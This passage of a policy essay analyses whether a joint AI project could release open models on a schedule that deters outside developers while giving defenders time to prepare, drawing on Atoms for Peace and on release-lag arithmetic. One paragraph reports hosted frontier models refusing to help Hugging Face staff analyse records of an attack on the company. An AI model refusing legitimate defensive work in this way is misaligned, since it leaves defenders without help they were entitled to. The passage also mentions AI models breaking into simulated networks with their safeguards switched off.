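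| Capability | First reached | 6-month lag | 12-month lag | 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulated network attack | April 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
| Critical cyber level | September 2026 | March 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |

Outsiders released a model that could complete the network attack sooner than any of these schedules would have. Kimi K3 completed it in July, about three months after Mythos Preview, and Moonshot published the weights that month. GLM-5.3 followed in August. If a project had released its April model in October, the capability would already have been public, at least in an unreliable form. But the best closed models had completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts by July, so an equally reliable free model could still have added to the danger.

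The Critical level is a much larger step. AISI's newer test, Zero Energy, simulates a better-defended company with no route deliberately planted for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra's typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

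In these tests, the models had their safeguards switched off and attacked a small network with no human defenders and some of Windows' protections disabled. A mistake in the network's setup also gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help.

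Open models had probably not reached this level by early December 2026, since Haigh expected them to reach it during 2027, based on an AISI estimate that open releases trail the frontier by four to six months. Counting from September 2026, they would reach it between January and March 2027, or in April if the gap were seven months. A project that released its models after six months would publish in March, at about the same time as its open competitors. If it waited 12 months, it would publish five to eight months after them.

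The forecast could easily be wrong, because open developers may not keep up their recent pace. The American restrictions on overseas computing that began in November may already have delayed Z.ai's next model. If open developers took ten months to reach Astra's level instead of six, they would get there in July 2027, and the project's March release would put the capability on the internet four months early. The project would have to decide how long to wait without knowing how quickly outsiders were catching up, and it could not take the model back if it released it too soon.

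Shorter lags give defenders less time to prepare. In the April 2026 example, a three-month lag was the only one considered that seriously threatened closed developers. A project with that lag would publish an Astra-level model in December 2026. If defenders needed 12 months to prepare, they would be nine months short, compared with five to eight months short if the project published nothing and outsiders continued at their present pace.

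## What happened when nuclear technology was shared under Atoms for Peace?

A joint project that published its models would spread a technology with both ordinary and dangerous uses, partly to discourage others from developing it themselves. Starting in the 1950s, the United States made a comparable offer with nuclear technology. It helped other countries with nuclear research and power, and in return expected them not to develop nuclear weapons. Political scientists have since tried to measure whether this help slowed the weapons' spread or sped it up.

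### The offer and its conditions

American officials first considered something closer to a joint project. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a US government study, concluded that atomic energy and atomic weapons depended on much the same industry and technology. It proposed an international organisation with a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The US proposed a version of this idea, the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

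President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" in a speech to the UN in December 1953. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, co-written by the political scientist Sophia Hatz, describes his proposal as a grand bargain in which countries would accept international oversight and limits on weapons development in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology and expertise. The offer also served Cold War aims by reinforcing American technological leadership and helping to contain Soviet influence.

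Suppliers carried out the bargain mainly through agreements with one country at a time. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) compiled data on more than 2,000 of these agreements from 1950 to 2000. Some covered training for scientists, or small research reactors for teaching and experiments. Others covered power reactors, which generate electricity, and their fuel.

Recipients needed a continuing supply of fuel. The most common type of power reactor runs on enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the easily split isotope than natural uranium. Uranium for reactor fuel usually contains 3% to 5% of this isotope, and uranium for a bomb about 90%. The same kind of plant can enrich uranium to either level, so a country that enriches its own fuel is much closer to being able to make a bomb. A country can also get bomb material by reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor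 fuel.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, gives its members technical help and sends inspectors to check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and the treaty confirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Some critics call this right a loophole, because a country can use it to justify building enrichment or reprocessing plants.

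India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the US had supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. Suppliers then tightened their terms. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), the US opposed planned exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan during the 1970s. In each case, it at least partly succeeded in stopping the export or adding safeguards.

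In 1978 the US made nuclear exports conditional on inspections at all of a country's nuclear facilities, including those it had built without American help. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an organisation of exporting countries, adopted the same condition in 1992. Cleary reports in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* that only two US agreements, with the United Arab Emirates in 2009 and later with Taiwan, had met the stricter "Gold Standard", which requires the recipient to give up making nuclear fuel.

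Decades after Eisenhower's speech, the US could therefore correct some of its early mistakes. Countries still wanted its fuel and equipment, so it could impose new conditions on technology it had already shared.

### Whether civilian help led to weapons

Fuhrmann found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, made these outcomes more likely. He concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

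Other studies examined narrower kinds of help. Matthew Kroenig's 2010 book, *Exporting the Bomb*, studied "sensitive" assistance, meaning bomb designs or the technology for enrichment and reprocessing. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's technical aid for producing and handling nuclear fuel. Miller lists both among the studies that link foreign help to a higher chance of pursuing or acquiring nuclear weapons. If Brown and Kaplow are right, the agency responsible for inspections was also making proliferation more likely.

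These correlations are hard to interpret because suppliers chose whom to help. A companion article, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009), found very little support for the idea that norms and non-proliferation explained their choices. If suppliers mostly helped allies that were under threat, those allies might have wanted a bomb anyway. Fuhrmann and four other scholars, including Kroenig, also discussed his main finding in a published exchange, *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues 2010).

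Miller's article challenges the conventional view more directly. He counts a country as having a nuclear energy programme if it has a power reactor operating or under construction. By that measure, 28 countries had energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued weapons, including Japan, Finland and West Germany. Of the 17 countries that pursued weapons after 1954, only five had started an energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a working power reactor.

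He then compared how likely countries with and without power reactors were to start a weapons programme. Each observation is one country in one year. The last column, calculated from his percentages, gives the approximate number of weapons programmes each one represents.

| Countries by year, 1954–2000 | Observations | Chance of starting a weapons programme that year | Programmes started |
|---|---|---|---|
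| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |
| Neither | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |

The chance in the third row is more than double that in the fourth, which gives some support to the conventional view. But this depends on four cases, including Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began. When Miller left Iran out of his analysis, the estimated effect shrank and was no longer close to statistical significance.

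Rich industrial countries are more able to build both power reactors and bombs, so Miller also ran nine statistical models, most of which controlled for wealth, industry or politics. None showed a significant link between energy programmes and the pursuit of weapons, and seven of the nine estimates were slightly negative. Miller acknowledges that these tests could miss a moderate effect because weapons programmes are so rare. Energy programmes also made little difference to whether countries that pursued weapons got them. Four of the nine countries that pursued weapons while they had an energy programme got a bomb, compared with three of the eight that pursued them without one.

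Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Fuhrmann counted all kinds of civilian nuclear help. Miller left out research reactors, including the kind India used, and counted only countries that had begun building power reactors. More than 20 countries signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Training and research may therefore have made weapons more likely, while a working power industry did not.

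Miller gives two reasons why a nuclear power industry might hold a country back from building weapons. The industry attracts the attention of foreign suppliers, inspectors and intelligence agencies, who are then more likely to notice a weapons programme. It also gives the country more to lose from sanctions, which could cut off its fuel. Countries that wanted to avoid this attention could pursue weapons without power reactors. Israel secretly built a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help, and Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981.

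Both of Miller's reasons depend on controls that governments added because they feared nuclear power would spread weapons. His results are therefore evidence about sharing with inspections and a continuing need for foreign fuel. They are weak evidence about sharing without either, as would happen if a model were published. Published weights are more like training and research reactors, because the recipient keeps the ability and doesn't need the supplier again.

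### Cheap fuel as a reason not to enrich uranium

The supply of enriched uranium is the closest nuclear parallel to crowding out. The US had built large enrichment plants for its weapons programme and later used them to supply foreign reactors. Other countries could then generate nuclear electricity without paying for their own enrichment plants.

American officials understood that this gave them influence. A May 1974 US government study listed "dependence on external supply" among the ways to keep influence over foreign nuclear programmes. Miller reports that the Soviet Union used fuel to control its clients' programmes in a similar way.

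The policy seems to have suited countries with few reactors. Miller notes that enrichment is hard to justify economically for a small nuclear energy programme. When he wrote, 31 countries had working power reactors, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type, so at least 19 either imported their rods or used another type of reactor. These figures don't cover uranium enrichment, which is a separate step, but they show how widely countries accepted foreign supply.

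An illustrative calculation shows why size mattered. If an enrichment plant cost $300 million a year to own and run, and imported enriched uranium cost $40 million a year for each reactor, a country would need eight reactors before its own plant was cheaper. If the supplier halved its price, the country would need more than 15. A country with three reactors would save a lot by importing at either price, but one planning 40 would build a plant unless the foreign price fell below $7.5 million per reactor. (In practice, a larger plant would cost more.)

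A country might also value independence. In the same example, a country with three reactors pays $120 million a year for imports. If it valued a secure supply at another $200 million a year, it would build its own plant despite the cost. A supplier that seems unreliable can increase this value.

In mid-1974, within about two months of the government study, the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new enrichment contracts because it had already committed all its capacity. The halt gave other countries a reason not to depend on American supply, but it can't have caused the main European projects, which were already under way. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1970 to build enrichment plants together, and France had formed a rival consortium, Eurodif, with several other countries in 1973. The halt presumably made it easier for both to find customers and political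 support.

American fuel therefore probably deterred many small countries from enriching uranium, but it didn't deter the industrial countries that had the most reason to do so. Europe similarly built Galileo even though GPS was free. The countries that built enrichment plants were also the ones most capable of competing with the US.

If a joint AI project withheld a model for safety reasons, a government counting on the release would see the delay much as reactor owners saw the 1974 halt. The government could probably respond faster than they did, since an enrichment plant takes years to build.

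### What published models lack

The table compares reactors and their fuel with the two ways in which a joint project could share a model.

| Feature | Reactors and fuel | Published weights | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on recipients | The supplier chooses its customers and can require a treaty | Anyone can download the model, and licence terms are hard to enforce | The owner chooses its users and sets the terms |
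| Inspection | Inspectors can check material and equipment | The owner can't see who uses the model or how | The owner can monitor every request |
| Recall | The supplier can stop sending fuel | Impossible | The owner can end access at any time |
| Continuing supply | A reactor needs new fuel every year or two | The model keeps working, but newer versions depend on the owner | The user depends on the owner for every request |
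| Civilian and dangerous uses | Reactor fuel needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb | Filtering the training data may remove some knowledge | The owner can block dangerous questions and answers |

The last row is the most contested. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that nuclear technology has a sharp line between civilian and military use, and that AI does not. The same AI system might help a scientist design drugs and a terrorist make neurotoxins. They say that the US has nuclear arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and agree not to enrich uranium.

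This overstates how clear the line is between peaceful and military nuclear technology. If only two agreements met the Gold Standard, most of the partner countries have not given up enrichment altogether. Miller notes that an energy programme can use reprocessing to reduce waste and recycle plutonium for fuel, although Klyman and Piliero say it has no peaceful purpose. Even ordinary power reactors produce plutonium that could be used in a weapon.

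Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and they know roughly what level a bomb requires. No comparable measurement exists for AI models, and retraining can change how a model scores on the tests that do exist.

### Hosted access as the closer match

Hosted access has most of the features that gave nuclear suppliers influence. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the US government could offer other countries, lists many ways the US could adjust such access, including offering specialised models instead of general ones, blocking certain outputs, limiting how many copies run or how fast they run, and varying how closely it monitors use.

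The essay also suggests sharing models one to three generations behind the best American systems, which resembles the crowding-out strategy's use of older models. But it favors access that the US can monitor and withdraw, in return for commitments from recipients. If the US kept its best models private, the older ones might still be better than anything else on the market, so recipients would have a reason to accept the conditions.

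The comparison with nuclear fuel has limits. A country can't learn to enrich uranium by using imported fuel, but an outside developer can distil a hosted model's answers to improve its own model. The hosted model's owner also sees only what happens on its servers, not what customers do in their own data centres. Nuclear inspectors similarly couldn't see weapons work that countries such as Iraq kept away from declared sites.

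An agreement on hosted access would therefore need a separate way to check whether recipients were training frontier models. Computing hardware is the most promising thing to inspect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review by Hatz (2025), describes a study of arms control by Mauricio Baker, who thinks checking AI agreements could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if governments focused on chips and prepared the methods early.

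Hosted access would also revive the fear of dependence that leads some governments to build their own AI. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn that a model's owner could threaten to withdraw it unless countries that relied on it adopted certain policies.

### Disputes over the nuclear analogy

Some writers think comparing AI with nuclear technology is a mistake. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. It also argues that AI has no scarce input that governments can control as tightly as enriched uranium or plutonium. Chips are the closest equivalent, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them to China, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer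 needs.

The remaining reason is that nuclear weapons and AI provide strategic value differently. A country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb changes how others treat it. AI's value rises gradually with performance, although a future breakthrough could change that. The US could share power reactors for decades without sharing the bomb, but a joint project that shared last year's model would give away part of the strategic advantage it was trying to protect.

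AI Frontiers also raises the possibility that open models closely following the frontier will be good enough for most business and military uses, which would give governments much less reason to stockpile advanced chips. This partly supports the crowding-out strategy, because free models could reduce other countries' interest in building frontier AI, and a government without the chips would find it harder to train a frontier model. But AI Frontiers counts the reduced need for chips as a further obstacle to non-proliferation, because controlling a small set of advanced hardware would no longer prevent those uses.

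Klyman and Piliero argue that since governments can't stop AI from spreading, they should instead limit what countries do with it. Their examples include a US–Soviet agreement on dangerous behaviour at sea, and the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. Under a similar rule for AI, a government might have to answer for an outside developer that published a dangerous model from its territory. This would put pressure on developers that wouldn't be deterred by a free model or the loss of customers.

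Hatz accepts many of these differences but defends limited uses of the analogy. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they often use that history for purposes other than copying institutions. It provides concepts for discussing competition between powerful states. It makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously, because governments considered international control of atomic energy in the 1940s. It also provides warnings, for which the differences between the technologies can be as informative as the similarities.

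The failure of the Baruch Plan is one such warning. Hatz cites a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when both superpowers were vulnerable to attack and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. A project that published models to stay ahead might meet the same objection. Lutnick's remarks about selling chips to China suggest that describing the models as a gift would not help much if the purpose was public.

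Dennis and colleagues note that the treaty's restrictions improved global security but left a lasting inequality between countries with and without nuclear weapons, and that this inequality has become more contentious over time. Governments that remember this history may be wary of another arrangement in which they receive the peaceful uses and a few powerful countries keep the rest.

### Sharing benefits without a joint project

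Several proposals would adapt the Atoms for Peace bargain to AI without pooling development in one project. The best known is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), which proposes that a coalition led by the US and its democratic allies regulate the safety of its own frontier AI, share the benefits with other countries, and restrict dangerous technology. O'Keefe told Lawfare that these three commitments follow the pattern of Atoms for Peace and the IAEA. According to Hatz's summary, the coalition would also withhold essential inputs, such as advanced chips, from countries that stayed outside.

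*Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* argues that the bargain probably would not transfer easily to AI. AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material, and nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced model is safe. Restricting chips could also deepen geopolitical divisions and provoke an AI arms race. The paper instead suggests that the parties agree in advance on thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Development would continue as normal until tests showed that a model had crossed one, and the parties' commitments would then take effect.

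Dennis and colleagues (2025) divide the benefits a country could receive under such a bargain into resources for building AI, such as subsidised computing power; access to finished systems, such as cheap use of a model; and money, such as a share of the profits. They point out that each could also work as an incentive to follow safety rules.

They warn that sharing could put more developers at the frontier, which might push all of them to cut back on safety tests. This is the reverse of the crowding-out argument. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what a country receives. Chips, data and training methods help it build its own model, while a finished model gives it less reason to do so. Published weights fall somewhere in between, because an outsider can use them as a product or as the base for its next model.

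Benefit sharing could also help the countries that need it most without affecting the project's lead. In one example, Dennis and colleagues estimate that moderate use of an advanced model costs about $18 a month, or about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Few countries where that price is a serious obstacle have developers close to the frontier, so this reason for sharing models has little to do with deterring competitors. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing schemes may be redundant if free models and falling prices spread the benefits anyway.

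Others have tried to build restrictions into the sharing itself. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines payments to poorer countries with technology transfer and a commitment not to spread dangerous capabilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) focuses on enforcement. It examines how governments could be sure that nobody was carrying out secret or unsafe training runs, and what would persuade countries to take part.

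A country that already had a strong AI programme would be the hardest to persuade. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes between sharing benefits, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, and sharing power. It argues that money or monitored access might not be enough to persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, because China could fear that the US would break its promises once it had full control of the technology. The US might therefore have to offer security guarantees or real influence over how it used its most advanced models, and publishing an older model would provide neither.

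According to the essay, if one country's AI also became powerful enough, that country might be able to break almost any earlier agreement with few consequences, so other countries would have less reason to trust its promises. A joint project that extended its lead would make this fear more reasonable, unless the countries giving up their own programmes had a say in running it.

One partial solution is to proceed in reversible steps. In the essay's example, China would at first halt its most advanced AI work without dismantling the programme, so that it could restart if the US broke the agreement. This would give China some security but leave it a capable competitor, with its staff and computers in place. The US would have to maintain the agreement to keep its lead, whereas the crowding-out strategy tries to make the competitor's staff and investors leave.

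## Is there a release rule that deters outsiders without spreading dangerous capabilities?

To drive away an outsider's investors without endangering the public, a joint project has to publish its models early enough to undercut the outsider's sales but late enough for defenders to prepare. It can do both only if defenders are ready before the outsider has recovered its costs.

### The combined condition

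A fixed release lag *L* therefore has to be at least the adaptation buffer *A* and shorter than the outsider's break-even lag *L*\*:

*A* ≤ *L* < *L*\*.

If defenders need nine months, any release lag from nine months to just under 12 works in the base example, where *L*\* is 12 months. If the release also halves the outsider's training cost and cuts the outsider's own lag to three months, *L*\* falls to seven months and no release lag works. A release after eight months would be too early for defenders and too late to deter the outsider.

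The table gives the range of lags, in months, that would satisfy the condition.

| Months defenders need | *L*\* = 7 | *L*\* = 10 | *L*\* = 12 | *L*\* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6–7 | 6–10 | 6–12 | 6–20 |
| 9 | None | 9–10 | 9–12 | 9–20 |
| 12 | None | None | None | 12–20 |

A window exists only if the outsider's unsubsidised training cost is more than *A* − *m* months of revenue. If the outsider trails by four months and defenders need nine, this threshold is five months. The outsider in the base example needs eight months of revenue to pay for training, so there is a window. A $100 million subsidy would cut those eight months to four and close the window.

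Defenders also need different amounts of time for different threats, and a single model has many abilities, so a fixed lag would have to be long enough for the slowest defenders. If hospitals needed two years, the lag would far exceed *L*\* in most of these examples.

While an open-weight outsider trails the project by only four months, defenders get four months whatever the project does. The project could then publish after four months without shortening defenders' time, and the outsider would have no time to sell its model. As outsiders gave up, the project would have to lengthen its lag to at least nine months to protect defenders. Outsiders would stay away if *L*\* were 12 months, but if it were seven, they would come back before the lag reached nine.

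Waiting also helps only if defenders use the time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, derives the chance that selected defenders finish protecting themselves before attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and the delay lasts τ years, the chance is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

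Under Commey's illustrative rates, defenders need about five months on average and attackers about 13, so a nine-month delay gives defenders a 67% chance of finishing first. If an open-weight outsider cut the attackers' average wait to four months, that chance would fall to 45%, and even an unlimited delay by the project would barely raise it. Removing the outsider would help defenders much more than waiting longer, which is a safety argument for crowding out.

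### Six rules compared

A calendar is only one possible rule. The table compares it with five others.

| Rule | Deterrence | Danger | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar lag | Good if the lag falls inside the window | Sudden jumps in ability reach the public on schedule | Easy, since anyone can check the date |
| Release once safety tests are passed | Poor if models often fail | Low if the tests are good | Hard, since tests can't prove that an ability is absent |
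| Match the best outside open model | Weak, since the project is never ahead | Little beyond what outsiders have already released | Fairly easy for general ability, harder for dangerous skills |
| Open models kept weak in biology, cyber and AI research | Moderate for ordinary uses, none in the withheld fields | Lower, unless users restore the skills | Hard |
| Cheap hosted access in place of weights | Strong against hosted rivals, weak against open ones | Low while the safeguards hold | Easy for the project, harder for anyone else |
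| Open release with limits on outside training | Strongest where the limits hold | Depends on the models released | Moderate, since inspectors can count chips but may miss secret sites |

None of these would cost much compared with the project itself, except that filtering the training data to keep models weak would require a separate pretraining run.

### Timetables and safety tests

The closest published proposal to such a rule concerns American companies. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed independent risk evaluations. The institute attributes the popularity of Chinese models partly to American releases being one-off events that nobody can plan around. It argues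 that there is a zone, "even if it is narrow", in which releases are strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property.

Combining a schedule with a test narrows the zone further for a project that wants to deter outsiders. Suppose the project has a nine-month lag. If it publishes on time, the outsider in the base example takes in $125 million and loses $75 million. If the project's model fails its tests and is never released, the outsider can sell its own for 18 months, take in $450 million and make a $250 million profit. The outsider therefore expects to break even if it thinks the project's model has a 23% chance of failing. With an 11-month lag, it expects to break even at 9%.

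A stricter test would protect the public better, but it would fail more models and encourage more outsiders to compete. This conflict may grow as models improve. *Beyond the Binary* raises the possibility that some models will never be safe to release openly. If frontier models reached that point, a project that kept to its tests would stop openly releasing new models, and only outsiders would still do so.

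Releasing models on a fixed schedule without tests would be more predictable, but a model's age is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's frontier closed models on a test of practical knowledge for dangerous biology. A project could openly release a model that was well behind the frontier overall but still gave nearly the best biology advice available.

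Outsiders would plan around a published date. An outsider that trails by four months, and knows the project will publish after nine, would have five months of sales before the release, worth $125 million. It could train a model that costs less than that. The model would probably be weaker, so the project would gain something, but the outsider would keep its staff and its place in the market. Under a testing rule, outsiders would also have an incentive to find dangers in the project's models, since each discovery might delay a release. Those discoveries could be useful to everyone else, though inconvenient for the project.

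### Matching what outsiders publish

Under a matching rule, the project would keep a tested model ready and publish it only when an outsider released an open model of equal ability. Each release would then add little danger. Successful crowding out would otherwise make later releases more dangerous, but under this rule the project would publish nothing if outsiders published nothing.

The lag would be short at present. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. If defenders need nine months, a release three months after the frontier leaves them six months short, but the outsider has caused that shortfall.

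The rule works like a shop's promise to match any competitor's price, because an outsider would know that it could never be the only developer offering the best free model. But users would have little reason to switch to a model that was only as good as the one they had, and an outsider that sold only hosted access would never trigger a release. Open developers could also delay the trigger by publishing their weights later. According to Commey, Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 eleven days before publishing the weights. A developer facing a matching rule could extend that gap to several months and earn income from hosting in the meantime.

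The project would have to match its models to outsiders' on dangerous skills separately from general ability. An outsider's model might equal the project's on average but know much less biology, so releasing the project's model could add real danger while appearing to follow the rule.

### Specialising in what the project withholds

The project could openly release newer models if it kept them weak in biology, cyber and AI research, since the longest adaptation buffers presumably apply to those fields. But outsiders would then know exactly which customers the project had decided not to serve, and could build models for them.

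If the outsider in the base example earned 45% of its revenue from the withheld fields, that income would cover its training cost whatever the release date. Few developers now earn that large a share from security firms or biology laboratories, but programming is a large market that overlaps with cyber and AI research.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the demand. After an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, the company's staff wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. Commey reports that hosted frontier models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work with the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. A project model with its cyber skills removed would presumably have been little help either. This is only one case, and nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse legitimate defenders.

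A free model good at everything except hacking and biology would take away outsiders' safest business and leave them with the most dangerous. Outsiders that published their weights would then spread the abilities the project had withheld, which would be worse than ordinary competition. The rule would therefore need to come with a legitimate way for hospitals, security teams and biologists to get full-strength models.

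### Hosted access and vetted users

Hosted access largely avoids the combined condition. Because the project would still control the model, it could offer a recent one, perhaps a few weeks old. That would hurt hosted outsiders far more than a nine-month-old download would. Attackers might still get past the safeguards, so the project might need to reserve its most dangerous capabilities for vetted customers.

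Outsiders would respond by marketing their independence. Mistral, the French open-weight developer, recently raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion, and Xataka's *Frenar la IA suena a proteger a la humanidad* describes sovereign AI with open weights as its main selling point. A service that foreign governments control would not be a substitute for that at any price. Cheap hosted access might also push closed developers towards publishing their weights, as Habibi's model suggests.

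A compromise is to give the weights only to selected organisations. *Beyond the Binary* recommends verified-access programmes for models above a danger threshold, modelled on biomedical databases that check researchers' credentials before sharing patients' data. Commey suggests a similar arrangement for operators of critical infrastructure, who could keep a vetted model inside their own systems. Selective release would win some customers who can't use a hosted service, but the project couldn't include many of them, since one leaked copy would amount to a public release.

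### Open release with limits on training

Limits on outside training could create a release window where none existed. In the unfavourable example, where *L*\* is seven months, a shortage of computing power that doubled the outsider's training cost would raise *L*\* to 11 months, so the project could publish after nine or ten. Free models would also make the limits easier to accept, because companies would lose less by not training their own.

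The limits would have to take account of the models the project gives away. About a quarter of the computing used to train Cursor's Composer 2 went into its free base model. If a law counted only an outsider's own training, a company in Cursor's position could use its whole allowance on top of the free base and exceed the intended limit by a third.

In discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant argued that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to make limits on large data centres irrelevant. Another replied that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but gave no source for the figure. A third pointed out that the American and Chinese governments could probably run secret projects with more computing power and knowledge than anyone else. Limits would therefore be most reliable against companies, but least reliable against the outsiders that free models also fail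 to deter.

Limits on training might also provoke a response from China. Brookings argues that banning Chinese open models would discourage innovation and invite retaliation. It compares such a ban with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices in the US and faster Chinese growth elsewhere. Limits on training differ from a ban on using models, but China could see both as attempts to hold it back. Plan A's central element is a joint regulatory regime with China, which avoids this problem, as one of its contributors explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. If China agreed to that, the project would no longer need to crowd out Chinese developers.

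### Would members keep to the schedule?

These rules deter outsiders only if the outsiders and their investors expect the project to follow them. Suppose criminals used one of the project's models to shut down a hospital network. The project couldn't recall the model, so suspending further releases would be its members' most visible response, and their parliaments would probably demand it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that a single misuse incident could discredit openness altogether. If investors put the chance of a suspension at 23%, a nine-month lag would deter the outsider in the base example no better than if the project's models had a 23% chance of failing their tests.

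Companies have given investors reasons to doubt that open releases will continue. Mark Zuckerberg still argues for open models, but Fast Company Middle East notes that Meta has largely given up on them, and the magazine expects the cost of frontier development to push other companies the same way. A publicly funded project would be under less commercial pressure, but a new government in one large member country could also lead it to stop releasing models openly.

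Members could make it harder for themselves to cancel a release by giving tested weights to trustees in several countries, with instructions to publish on the agreed date unless a large majority objected. They could also deposit money that would go to customers if a release came late. Stronger commitments, however, would make it harder to stop a release after someone discovered a new danger. A replacement clause might ease this conflict. If a model failed its tests, the project would still publish on the promised date, but with the best version that passed. Customers with ordinary needs would get something useful, and the outsider could not count on a missed release.

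The members would also need an agreed way to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for lacking one. In the scenario, American and Chinese regulators disagree about whether a Chinese company's new training technique is safe, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. If a joint project settled disputes over releases that way, investors would have to guess the outcome each time.

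Success would also tempt the project's members to stop releasing their older models. Once outsiders had closed and their staff had moved on, members could keep those models for themselves for a while without attracting new competitors. One commenter on that critique argues that for any plan that avoids concentrating power, there is a similar plan that concentrates it in the hands of whoever carries out the plan, and that they will always prefer the second. One of Plan A's authors accepted that governments might switch to a worse version of the plan, but replied that other plans have the same weakness. That is a fair comparison between plans, but it gives a country considering whether to close its own AI programme little reason to trust the project.

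### Concentration of power

A joint project that deliberately drove out its rivals would leave a few governments in control of the most capable AI. According to Fast Company Middle East, Zuckerberg argues that having a few large companies control powerful closed models while working closely with government would be more dangerous than distributing open models widely. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but a project with no serious competitors would be an extreme case of the concentration of power he describes. Its members could decide which countries got the newest models, which uses to forbid and whose safety concerns mattered.

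Independent safety research would suffer too. Outside developers employ people who study their own advanced models and sometimes find problems that others have missed. If those developers stopped training, only the project's staff and chosen evaluators could examine a new model in the months before its release. Nine months of progress is about 11 points on Epoch AI's index, while Epoch estimated in 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by 8 points. Outside researchers limited to the project's published weights would therefore be further from the frontier than they are now. Nathan Lambert raised a related worry in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* in 2025, that academics would have plenty of computing power but only models that no longer resembled the frontier.

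The usual reply is that open release spreads access. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter from July 2026, argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* also credits open models with preventing concentration of power, provided society has strong defences against misuse.

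This reply is right about last year's abilities, but the weights would not give a university any say over the next model, and the outsiders who now provide an alternative would be gone. The letter's signatories were also defending an open market with many developers, whereas a joint project would use the same kind of release to reduce the number of developers.

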